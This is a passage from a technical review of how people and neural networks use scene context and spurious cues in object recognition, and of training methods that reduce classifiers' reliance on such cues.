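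Students missed 24.9 percent of the objects that broke no rule and 45.0 percent of those that broke at least one. They might simply have become more reluctant to say "yes" when something looked odd, but then they would also have made fewer false reports. In fact they made slightly more, by 2.7 percentage points. A standard measure separates the ability to detect an object from the willingness to say "yes":

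$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-report rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The value is 0 for someone who says "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there. It fell from 1.62 with no broken rule to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three, so the odd placement made objects harder to detect.

People had no more trouble with a hydrant in a kitchen than with a hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street. They therefore use the detailed arrangement of a scene as well as its general type.

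Critics objected that a student who recognised a street could guess there was a mailbox at the marked spot without seeing it. Later experiments made guessing harder by asking people to name the object. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition is independent of attentional focus*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) showed twelve participants photographs for 80 milliseconds each, with an object pasted into the foreground. Participants correctly named 77.4 percent of the objects in fitting scenes, such as a priest in a church, and 56.0 percent in unfitting ones, such as a priest on a football field.

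Some of this difference could come from colour, since the priest's robes matched the church wall. In a second experiment, the researchers used grey pictures and paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. The gap shrank to 63.0 versus 49.7 percent. It also persisted when a cue had shown participants where to look. Asking participants to name the objects doesn't completely rule out guessing, because someone who glimpses a church may guess "priest".

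Neighbouring objects have an effect as well as backgrounds, as Davenport (2007) found. That case is closer to the arm and the dumbbell.

### The same photographs for people and networks

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) measured how the benefit of context depends on the object's size. Participants saw a box that marked the object's position, then the photograph for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word. Showing the whole photograph instead of only the rectangle around the object multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by 1.1 for the largest. The log-odds rule for combining cues predicts this pattern.

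Slightly blurred scenery helped people as much as sharp scenery, and seeing it for just 25 milliseconds before the object appeared had some effect. A background with the same fine texture but no recognisable content did not help. People apparently use what the scene is, not only its colours and patterns.

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared people with several networks on the same photographs. These research groups designed CATNet and CRTNet to combine an object with its surroundings, while Faster R-CNN is a standard object detector. Every network received the object's position. The table gives accuracy on the largest objects.

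| Viewer | Original photograph | Rectangle around the object only | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |
| CATNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% |
| CRTNet | 92.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.5% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 55.0% |

People were less accurate with an unfitting scene than with no scene, even though these objects were large. Part of the loss comes from the pasting, which lowered people's accuracy in fitting scenes too. The difference between the last two columns is therefore a fairer measure of how much the scene matters. It is 11.7 points for people, 31.3 for CATNet and 21.3 for CRTNet, but only 9.3 for Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector. So the two networks built to use context depended on it more than people did.

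The comparison can't be exact, because people saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed any word they liked, while the networks chose from 55 classes without a time limit. With a longer look, people would probably recognise nearly all of the large objects in any scene.

CRTNet contains a safeguard against misleading scenes. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings, then mixes them:

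$$y = p\,y_{\text{object}} + (1-p)\,y_{\text{object and scene}}$$

The weight $p$ is the network's estimated confidence in the first prediction. If the object alone gives "mug" a probability of 0.9 and an odd scene lowers this to 0.3, the final probability is 0.78 when $p = 0.8$ and 0.42 when $p = 0.2$. A clear view of the object therefore limits the scene's influence, though the 21.3-point difference shows that some influence remains.

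Bomatter and colleagues also used simulated rooms, in which they lifted an object into the air, moved it somewhere unlikely or enlarged it. All three changes lowered people's accuracy. The drop for enlarged objects is the most surprising, because larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Across twelve conditions, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.36 for CATNet. But a version of CRTNet that used only the object also reached 0.89, so the high correlation is not evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do.

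People and networks differ more clearly when the object is missing. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks beat people by a large margin at naming the absent object. When only the object was visible, people did better than the networks. The networks had learned links between backgrounds and labels that people don't know or don't use. Newer networks might do better on the object alone.

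*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that scenes also help vision-language models name objects that fit and distract them from objects that don't. *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) reports that models that use language to guide their inference reproduce people's sensitivity to context. This similarity doesn't imply that people and models use context in the same way.

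### An arm is not part of a dumbbell

An arm may help a person spot a dumbbell across a gym, but the person would not say the arm is part of the dumbbell. People can judge what an object probably is separately from what it consists of. In a second experiment, Biederman's group asked students to report whether an object was out of place, again after seeing the scene for 150 milliseconds. The students were better at noticing objects that broke more rules. A person has to recognise both a hydrant and a kitchen to see that the hydrant doesn't belong there.

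An ordinary classifier's class score can't represent this distinction, because an arm and a weight both increase it. A multimodal language model can describe the distinction, but its description doesn't necessarily determine which objects it detects. When researchers told Qwen2-VL to beware of the background, it reported more objects that weren't in the image than before.

People can't fully separate an object from its background either. In a study by Munneke and colleagues, the background changed what participants thought they saw, even though it was irrelevant to the task. But given time, a person who wrongly thinks an athlete is lifting a dumbbell can look at the athlete's hands and correct the mistake.

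### Cues that people fail to learn

Some cues that a network learns easily are almost impossible for people to learn, even when they are in plain view. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used invented figures made of coloured patches that formed five segments. Participants learned to sort the figures into five categories. In the main experiments, both the overall shape and a second cue indicated the category. The second cue was the position and colour of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size or the colour of the whole figure.

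In one version, the shape predicted the category in 80 percent of the training pictures and the second cue predicted it in all of them. A ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on the second cue, while people mostly relied on the shape. When the researchers removed the shape from the test pictures and left only the patch, the segment or the patch size, participants were right 18 to 24 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which 18 of 25 participants relied on.

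Malhotra and colleagues computed what an ideal statistical learner without any preferences should conclude from the same training pictures. This learner used both cues at once, unlike the network, which neglected the shape, and people, who neglected the cue that was always right.

The shape might have distracted people from the better cue, so the researchers ran the experiment again with no consistent shape. They then repeated it with new participants and told them which cue to use. They also showed these participants two examples, gave them three seconds per picture instead of one, and offered a larger bonus for correct answers.

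| Only cue to the category | People | People told about the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% | not tested |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% | above chance |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% | at chance |
| Colour and position of one patch | 17.5% | at chance |

The network learned all four cues. People who knew what to look for still failed with the last two, so discovering the cue was not the only difficulty. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people are limited by working memory, a limit the network does not have. To use the segment's colour, a person has to note five colours, work out which one matters and remember which category it goes with.

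Participants had only a few hundred practice pictures, and the researchers don't claim that people could never learn such cues. The result also explains some human-incongruent features better than others. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray is like the single patch, and a doctor may look at many X-rays without learning which hospital uses which token. An arm or a field of snow is large and obvious, more like the colour of the whole figure. People can learn cues of that kind, so feature blindness doesn't explain why they don't treat the arm as part of a dumbbell.

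### What might cause the difference

People can learn about objects by handling them, while a classifier only receives pictures. Someone who has picked up a dumbbell knows that an arm isn't part of it. Because CATNet has no such experience, Zhang and colleagues were surprised that it came close to human accuracy in many of their tests. Handling objects therefore doesn't seem necessary for using context. It might still explain the remaining gaps between CATNet and people, on small objects and on large objects in the wrong scene, but the experiments did not vary experience of handling objects.

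People could learn something similar from motion, since an arm and a dumbbell move apart when the lifter lets go, which a photograph can't show. This is plausible, but the experiments described above all used still pictures, so they don't test it.

It is hard to tell how much people use causal knowledge to recognise objects. People recognised objects in the simulated rooms less well when the objects floated, which could reflect their understanding of gravity. But CRTNet, which had learned only from photographs, also did worse, so the rarity of floating objects may be enough to explain the effect. Floating also disrupted the students in Biederman's study no more than an unlikely location did. Causal knowledge may have little influence on what people recognise at a quick glance, but may still determine what they say a dumbbell is.

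Varied experience may explain how people come to prefer shape. Malhotra and colleagues cite research in which intensive teaching of new categories gave very young children this preference, and networks can acquire it from training pictures in which texture is unreliable. But when Malhotra and colleagues trained a network with this preference on their coloured figures, it switched to whichever cue predicted the category better, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers. Experience doesn't explain why people keep preferring shape when another cue works better. A limit such as working memory is a better candidate for explaining that.

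### The cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known claim about how networks and people recognize objects differently is that networks rely more on texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. People tended to go by the shape and call it a cat, while standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it by texture as an elephant. This mismatch differs from the dumbbell's arm because elephant skin is a core feature of elephants, which people also associate with the animal, but the networks gave it far more weight than people did.

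The claim surprised many researchers because earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape without any special training and can predict how people judge shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list three flaws in the 2019 test:

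- The borrowed "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also object to the idea of a forced choice. A network may prefer texture when the two cues conflict because the texture is more prominent, and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. Their own test therefore weakens one cue at a time and measures

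$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue weakened}}{\text{accuracy on the original pictures}}$$

The study used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. Cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a handle. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakened the texture, and conversion to grey removed the colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose a category from a list of words instead of icons.

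| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffled pictures keep their textures, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still classify them well. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28 percent of its accuracy, which is good evidence against the strong version of the texture claim. The same design with modern training kept 62 percent, which suggests that the weakness isn't built into convolutional networks. However, modern training often includes covering parts of pictures, which may have prepared the network for this kind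 of damage.

The evidence that networks need local shape more than texture is weaker, because the two treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Comparing people and networks on the same treatment avoids this problem. With weakened texture, people kept 98 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent, so the network depended on texture more than people do, even if texture wasn't its main cue.

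The cues a network uses also depend on its task. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A field or a housing estate has no typical outline, so texture is a sensible cue for recognising it.

Many multimodal models still have difficulty joining local pieces into a whole. In *GestaltBench* (November 2026), a test of this ability, people and models named what they saw in the same 60 pictures, with the same questions and scoring. The two people averaged 66.67 percent, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00 percent, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33 percent and GPT-5.5 18.33 percent. Two people are a small sample, and on one type of picture in the full test, the best model scored higher than people, with 88.24 percent against 71.43 percent.

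### Equal answers, different strategies

A network can tolerate the same damage to a picture as people do and still process the picture differently. Researchers look for such differences with metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), the researchers chose a natural image $x$ and changed another image $x'$, starting from noise, until the two produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer:

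$$\min_{x'} \lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations in that layer. Class visualisation searches for features that raise a class score, whereas this procedure shows what the network is insensitive to. If people were insensitive to the same things, the new image should look to them like the same object. For late layers, people often couldn't recognise it at all. Other networks often couldn't recognise it either, which suggests that some of each network's insensitivities are specific to that network and not required by the task. Changes to the networks made the images more recognisable but did not eliminate the difference between networks and people. Later work such as *MAME* uses people's feedback to guide the search for metamers.

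*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared more directly where people and networks find the important features in a picture, and how each uses those features to choose a category. Among 84 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones matched people less on three sets of human data. The overview *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off.

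This is compatible with the finding by Burgert and colleagues that modern networks behaved more like people than the older one did, because the two studies measured different things. Burgert's group measured how much accuracy remains when a cue is removed, while Fel's group examined which parts of an intact picture matter. A network could handle shuffling as well as a person does and still classify the intact picture by a part that people ignore.

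The trade-off between accuracy and human-like strategies isn't inevitable. Fel and colleagues developed a training routine that brings a network's strategy closer to people's and also improves its accuracy. Ordinary training therefore drifts away from human strategies because nothing in it rewards finding them, not because they are worse.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, predicts that people and machines should end up with largely the same concepts. It makes three claims. First, a small summary of a physical system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. Second, everyday human concepts are such summaries. Third, many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. If $X$ is the full detail of a system, $Y$ is something distant in space or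 time, and $f(X)$ is the summary, then

$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

For a dumbbell, $X$ might include the position of every atom. Someone who wants to predict what will be on the rack next week needs little more than the dumbbell's shape, weight and location. The arm holding it today is mostly irrelevant. So the hypothesis implies that a learner with enough varied experience should represent the dumbbell separately from the arm.

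Some of the findings fit the idea that learners converge on human concepts. Networks trained only to classify photographs become sensitive to shape, and a CLIP model that learned from varied captioned pictures lost almost exactly as much accuracy as people when Burgert and colleagues weakened each cue. Networks of very different designs also tend to rely on the same features, but these include hummingbird feeders and patterns that no person can see. This suggests that learners do converge, but on concepts that differ from human ones.

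Metamers are evidence against convergence, at least in the details, because networks often can't recognise each other's metamers. The accuracy trade-off is also a problem for the hypothesis, because better learners should move towards the shared concepts rather than away from them. People's failure to learn the colour of one segment suggests that some human concepts reflect the limits of human memory as well as the structure of the world.

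A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a class label is a poor test of a concept. A network might represent dumbbells and arms separately but use both to predict the label "dumbbell", so its answer would be human-incongruent even if its concepts matched ours. The defender can also say that ImageNet is too narrow for the right concepts to emerge. Both replies are reasonable, but if every mismatch is blamed on the label or the data, no result could refute the hypothesis. A better test would be to train networks on increasingly varied pictures and check whether whatever represents the dumbbell stops responding to arms. Existing results are mixed, since networks trained on ImageNet-21k rely less on flags and feeders but are more sensitive to compression.

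## Attempts to remove the reliance

A developer's options for reducing a network's reliance on a cue depend on what they already know about the cue. SpuFix needs people to label the spurious directions first. Telling a multimodal model to ignore an object's surroundings had mixed results. Most other methods change how the network is trained. Some of these need a label for the cue on every training picture, while others need only a few extra pictures or one answer from a person.

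### When the cue is known and labelled

The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in about 95 percent of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.0 percent accuracy on average but only 63.7 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

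Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on the background has a loss of 0.05 on matching pictures and 2.0 on the 5 percent that don't match, for an average of about 0.15. A rule based on the bird has a loss of 0.2 on both kinds of picture, so ordinary training favors the background rule and group-robust training favors the bird rule. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so pictures from those groups change the network more.

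The group-robust objective isn't enough on its own, because a large network can memorise its training pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little to correct. In a second task, where the network classified hair colour and could use gender as a cue, group-robust and ordinary training both reached 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. With all settings tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 91.4 percent, while average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5 percent. Training on the four groups equally often gave 88.0 percent on the worst group and 95.1 percent on average, so most of the gain on this dataset comes from rebalancing.

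Average accuracy is likely to fall somewhat, because the background is good evidence in most of the pictures used to measure it. The labelling is a larger drawback, since somebody has to suspect the background in advance and record it for every training picture.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed far fewer of these labels. They trained a network as usual, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This changes the weights $w_{kj}$ in the formula for the class score but leaves every entry $\phi_j(x)$ unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent.

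This result suggests that the network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave them too little weight. The researchers also tested ordinary networks, without retraining them, on birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
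| Always | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatches between bird and background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. But all three networks had first trained on ImageNet, whose classes include hummingbirds, drakes and coucals, so they may have learned about birds there.

A version of the digit task from Shah and colleagues avoids this problem because those networks had no earlier training. When a digit in the top half of the picture predicted the label perfectly, the networks again relied on it alone and scored 0 percent on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the cue in the bottom half if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but recovery was much worse if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit predicted the label only 99 or 95 percent of the time, recovery was nearly as good as possible in every version.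 The claim that networks learn the core feature anyway therefore holds best when the training data include at least a few counterexamples.

Retraining a network's last layer takes minutes on one processor, but it can only reweight the features that the earlier layers provide. When tested on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet network based 21.4 percent of its answers on shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised that share to 34.0 percent, and training a whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81.4 percent. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by more than ten percentage points.

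### When there is more than one cue

Li and colleagues, who also built the watermark test ImageNet-W, made UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted cues instead of the one in Waterbirds. The network has to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the car in 95 percent of the training pictures, and so does an object beside it, such as a fireplug or a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25 percent of the pictures.

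The table shows how many points of accuracy each network loses when one or both cues are misleading, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix.

| Training | Cues labelled | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none in training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
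| Group-robust | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New last layer | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When only one cue had labels, each method reduced reliance on that cue but increased reliance on the other, which Li and colleagues compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. This happens partly because 95 percent of city cars on country backgrounds still have a city object beside them, so giving this group more weight rewards the network for using the object. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, though, because accuracy on images where both cues were misleading improved even when only one had labels.

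Some methods try to avoid the need for labels by training a network briefly and treating its mistakes as the counterexamples. Their results depend on which cue the network learns first. After one pass through UrbanCars, 82.6 percent of an ordinary network's answers matched the background, and after two passes the background and the object had about equal influence. When one such method, EIIL, used mistakes from the first pass, misleading backgrounds therefore lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points and misleading objects by 24.7. When it used mistakes from the second pass, the drops were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

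Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as those with swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The losses on UrbanCars fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer must know every cue and be able to alter it.

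Even one known cue can take several forms. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published an audit in August that looks for them. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, and a reference trained on balanced data. For each picture, the program divides the heatmaps into a grid and ranks the cells. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the three rankings, it removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ predicts and correlates the remainders:

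$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(r_{u\mid w},\, r_{v\mid w}\bigr)$$

A high value means the audited network's heatmap resembles the attribute network's in ways the reference doesn't explain. The program then groups pictures in which the same regions account for the resemblance.

Achara and colleagues found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns with different error rates, which an average over the whole dataset would have hidden. Suppressing the cue's regions inside the network while strengthening the object's regions generally narrowed the accuracy gaps between subgroups. The audit shows where to look for a suspected cue, but someone must first name the attribute and collect balanced data for the reference network.

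### Removing a cue inside the network

Suppressing a region works only if the cue's influence is still located there. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested how long it stays. They ran a network on a picture and on a matched copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. If $z$ is the class score for the original, $z^{-}$ the score for the copy and $z_l$ the score after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

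$$W_l=\frac{z-z_l}{z-z^{-}}$$

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 9 with water in the background and 5 without it. A replacement in an early layer that lowers the score to 5.4 removes 90 percent of the background's effect, while the same replacement in a late layer removes only 10 percent if it lowers the score to 8.6. In 86 to 93 percent of the pairs tested on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the share removed fell to a low level and stayed there in later layers, typically from about 60 percent of the way through the network.

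The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" applies only when a cue is replaced partway through the network, after earlier layers have spread its influence to other locations. This is a good reason to distrust corrections that blank out one region in a late layer. Deleting the cue from the photograph before the network receives it removes its influence, and the formula uses that deletion as its standard of complete removal.

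Wang and Lu trained a program to choose a suitable layer for each picture and reconstruct the activations there as if the cue were absent. Averaged over two network designs, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 77.3 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for ordinary training, 68.9 for group-robust training and 72.1 for Last Layer Ensemble. On Waterbirds it was 93.8 percent, compared with 91.0 for group-robust training. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it receives an outline of the cue with every test picture. It also needs matched pictures without the cue for training.

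### When every dumbbell has an arm

All the training methods so far need pictures in which the cue and the object come apart. Suppose there are none. Let $c$ be 1 if a picture shows a dumbbell and $s$ be 1 if it shows an arm, and suppose that $c$ and $s$ are equal in every training picture. If $\pi$ is the share of dumbbell pictures, the average loss of a rule $f(c,s)$ is

$$\pi\,\ell\bigl(f(1,1),1\bigr)+(1-\pi)\,\ell\bigl(f(0,0),0\bigr)$$

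The rule's answers for a dumbbell alone, $f(1,0)$, and an arm alone, $f(0,1)$, don't appear. A million more pictures of the same kind would make the estimates of the two terms that do appear more precise, but would provide no information about the missing ones. All four rules from the hummingbird table therefore fit equally well.

The ambiguity would be smaller in ImageNet, because arms also appear in pictures with other labels. Those pictures are evidence against the rules that treat an arm as enough for the label "dumbbell", but not against the rule that requires both an arm and a dumbbell.

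When a cue always appears with the same label in training, the labelled pictures can't show whether a model should use the cue or the object itself. Training still settles on a rule, for reasons such as simplicity bias. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that models with the same accuracy on held-out pictures can behave very differently in use because of arbitrary choices made in training. Group-robust training can't help, since two of its four combinations of label and cue have no pictures. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) predicts that existing corrections will fail when the correlation is complete. The information needed to choose the right rule has to come from somewhere other than the labelled pictures.

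### Keeping several readings and asking

One response is to have a model learn more than one rule and let a person choose between them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls the wider problem concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines as extending a concept or learned feature beyond the context in which it was learned.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a 2022 post by Aligned AI, describes a test for image classifiers that uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the label could refer to the expression or the word. A second, unlabelled set includes some smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression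 and one for the word. A person then needs to label only one conflicting picture to show which was intended.

Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 when 10 percent of the unlabelled pictures conflicted. By comparison, two copies of a classifier that reads only the word would average 0.75. The company had not yet published the method when it reported the score. The method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* can do the same task but tends to work best when about half the unlabelled pictures conflict.

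In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains that unlabelled pictures help show which features are worth separating. If every training picture shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But each curve of each digit would also predict the label, so there are hundreds of possible readings. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show which of these readings are worth separating. Likewise, photographs of dumbbells on a rack would separate the arm from the dumbbell, but nothing would separate the left weight from the right one, so nobody would need to ask about that distinction.

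The approach avoids the need for labels, but *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) notes that methods of this family rely on additional unlabelled data. If the unlabelled photographs also show an arm with every dumbbell, they add nothing. A person must also be able to tell the readings apart, which is easy when the cues are a word and a smile but harder when they involve compression traces. One commenter argued that the benchmark actually tests sorting pictures into four clusters. Aligned AI replied that it was a toy model of a tool for engineers who monitor a classifier in use.

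### Telling the network what to ignore

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, specify the unwanted cue inside the network instead. They made a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. To locate the background in the network's activations, they used 64 additional birds, each shown on both land and water. The average difference between the two versions gives a direction $v$. Training then minimises

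$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\bigr]$$

where $s(z)$ is the score computed from the activations $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product measures how much the score changes when the activations move along the background direction. If the score is a weighted sum with weights $w$, the penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is at right angles to $v$. The network can then still represent the background without using it. This is the simplest of several penalties that the researchers tried, and they call the approach reliance shaping.

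Ordinary training reached 51.6 percent on the worst group. When the researchers trained the whole network with a penalty at its last layer, the different versions reached 93 to 97.7 percent. Several details affected the result:

- With a fixed direction, the network moved the background information to another direction where the penalty didn't apply, so the program had to recompute $v$ regularly during training.
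- In a network with frozen early layers, a direction from the average difference gave about 90 percent, but one from a classifier trained to detect backgrounds gave about 80.
- The most accurate penalties tended to erase the background from the last layer, so a monitor there could no longer detect it.

The argument about the missing terms still applies to this method, because the 64 pairs show the same bird against different backgrounds, which the training pictures don't. The pairs need no bird labels, which saves work, but anyone who could photograph dumbbells with and without a hand could also label those photographs and train on them.

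Fel and colleagues also tried a medical version, in which every training X-ray with a collapsed lung showed a chest drain and no other X-ray did. With ordinary training, the classifier reached 33.3 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 56.0 percent when trained on balanced data. A language model picked out features that looked like evidence of something other than the disease. Training that penalised reliance on these features matched or exceeded 56.0 percent in several cases, although the language model had no labels for which X-rays showed drains.

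This is a promising way to find cues that nobody has named, but two things limit the result. The 600 X-rays used to compute the directions came from a set balanced for drains and disease, so drains did not predict disease there. Each test group also had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. Even the balanced classifier got 11 of the 25 wrong in its worst group.

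### Using human judgements as the standard

A developer who can't name the cue could still ask people which pictures belong together. Someone who sees a dumbbell in a hand, a dumbbell on a rack and an empty hand would probably pick the empty hand as the odd one out. A network trained on such answers can learn that the arm matters less than the bar and weights, even if nobody has listed arms as a problem.

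In a 2025 Nature paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate people's similarity judgements, then used it to adjust vision models already trained on large collections of pictures. The adjusted models agreed with people more closely and did better on a range of other tasks, including tests under distribution shift. These are general gains, so they don't establish how much less the models rely on any particular cue.

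The teacher extends a limited number of human answers to many more pictures, but its mistakes spread to the other models. Similarity judgements also reflect people's own associations. Given a dumbbell, a treadmill and a rolling pin, many people would pair the dumbbell with the treadmill because both belong in a gym. A network trained on that answer would learn to connect the dumbbell more closely with its usual surroundings.
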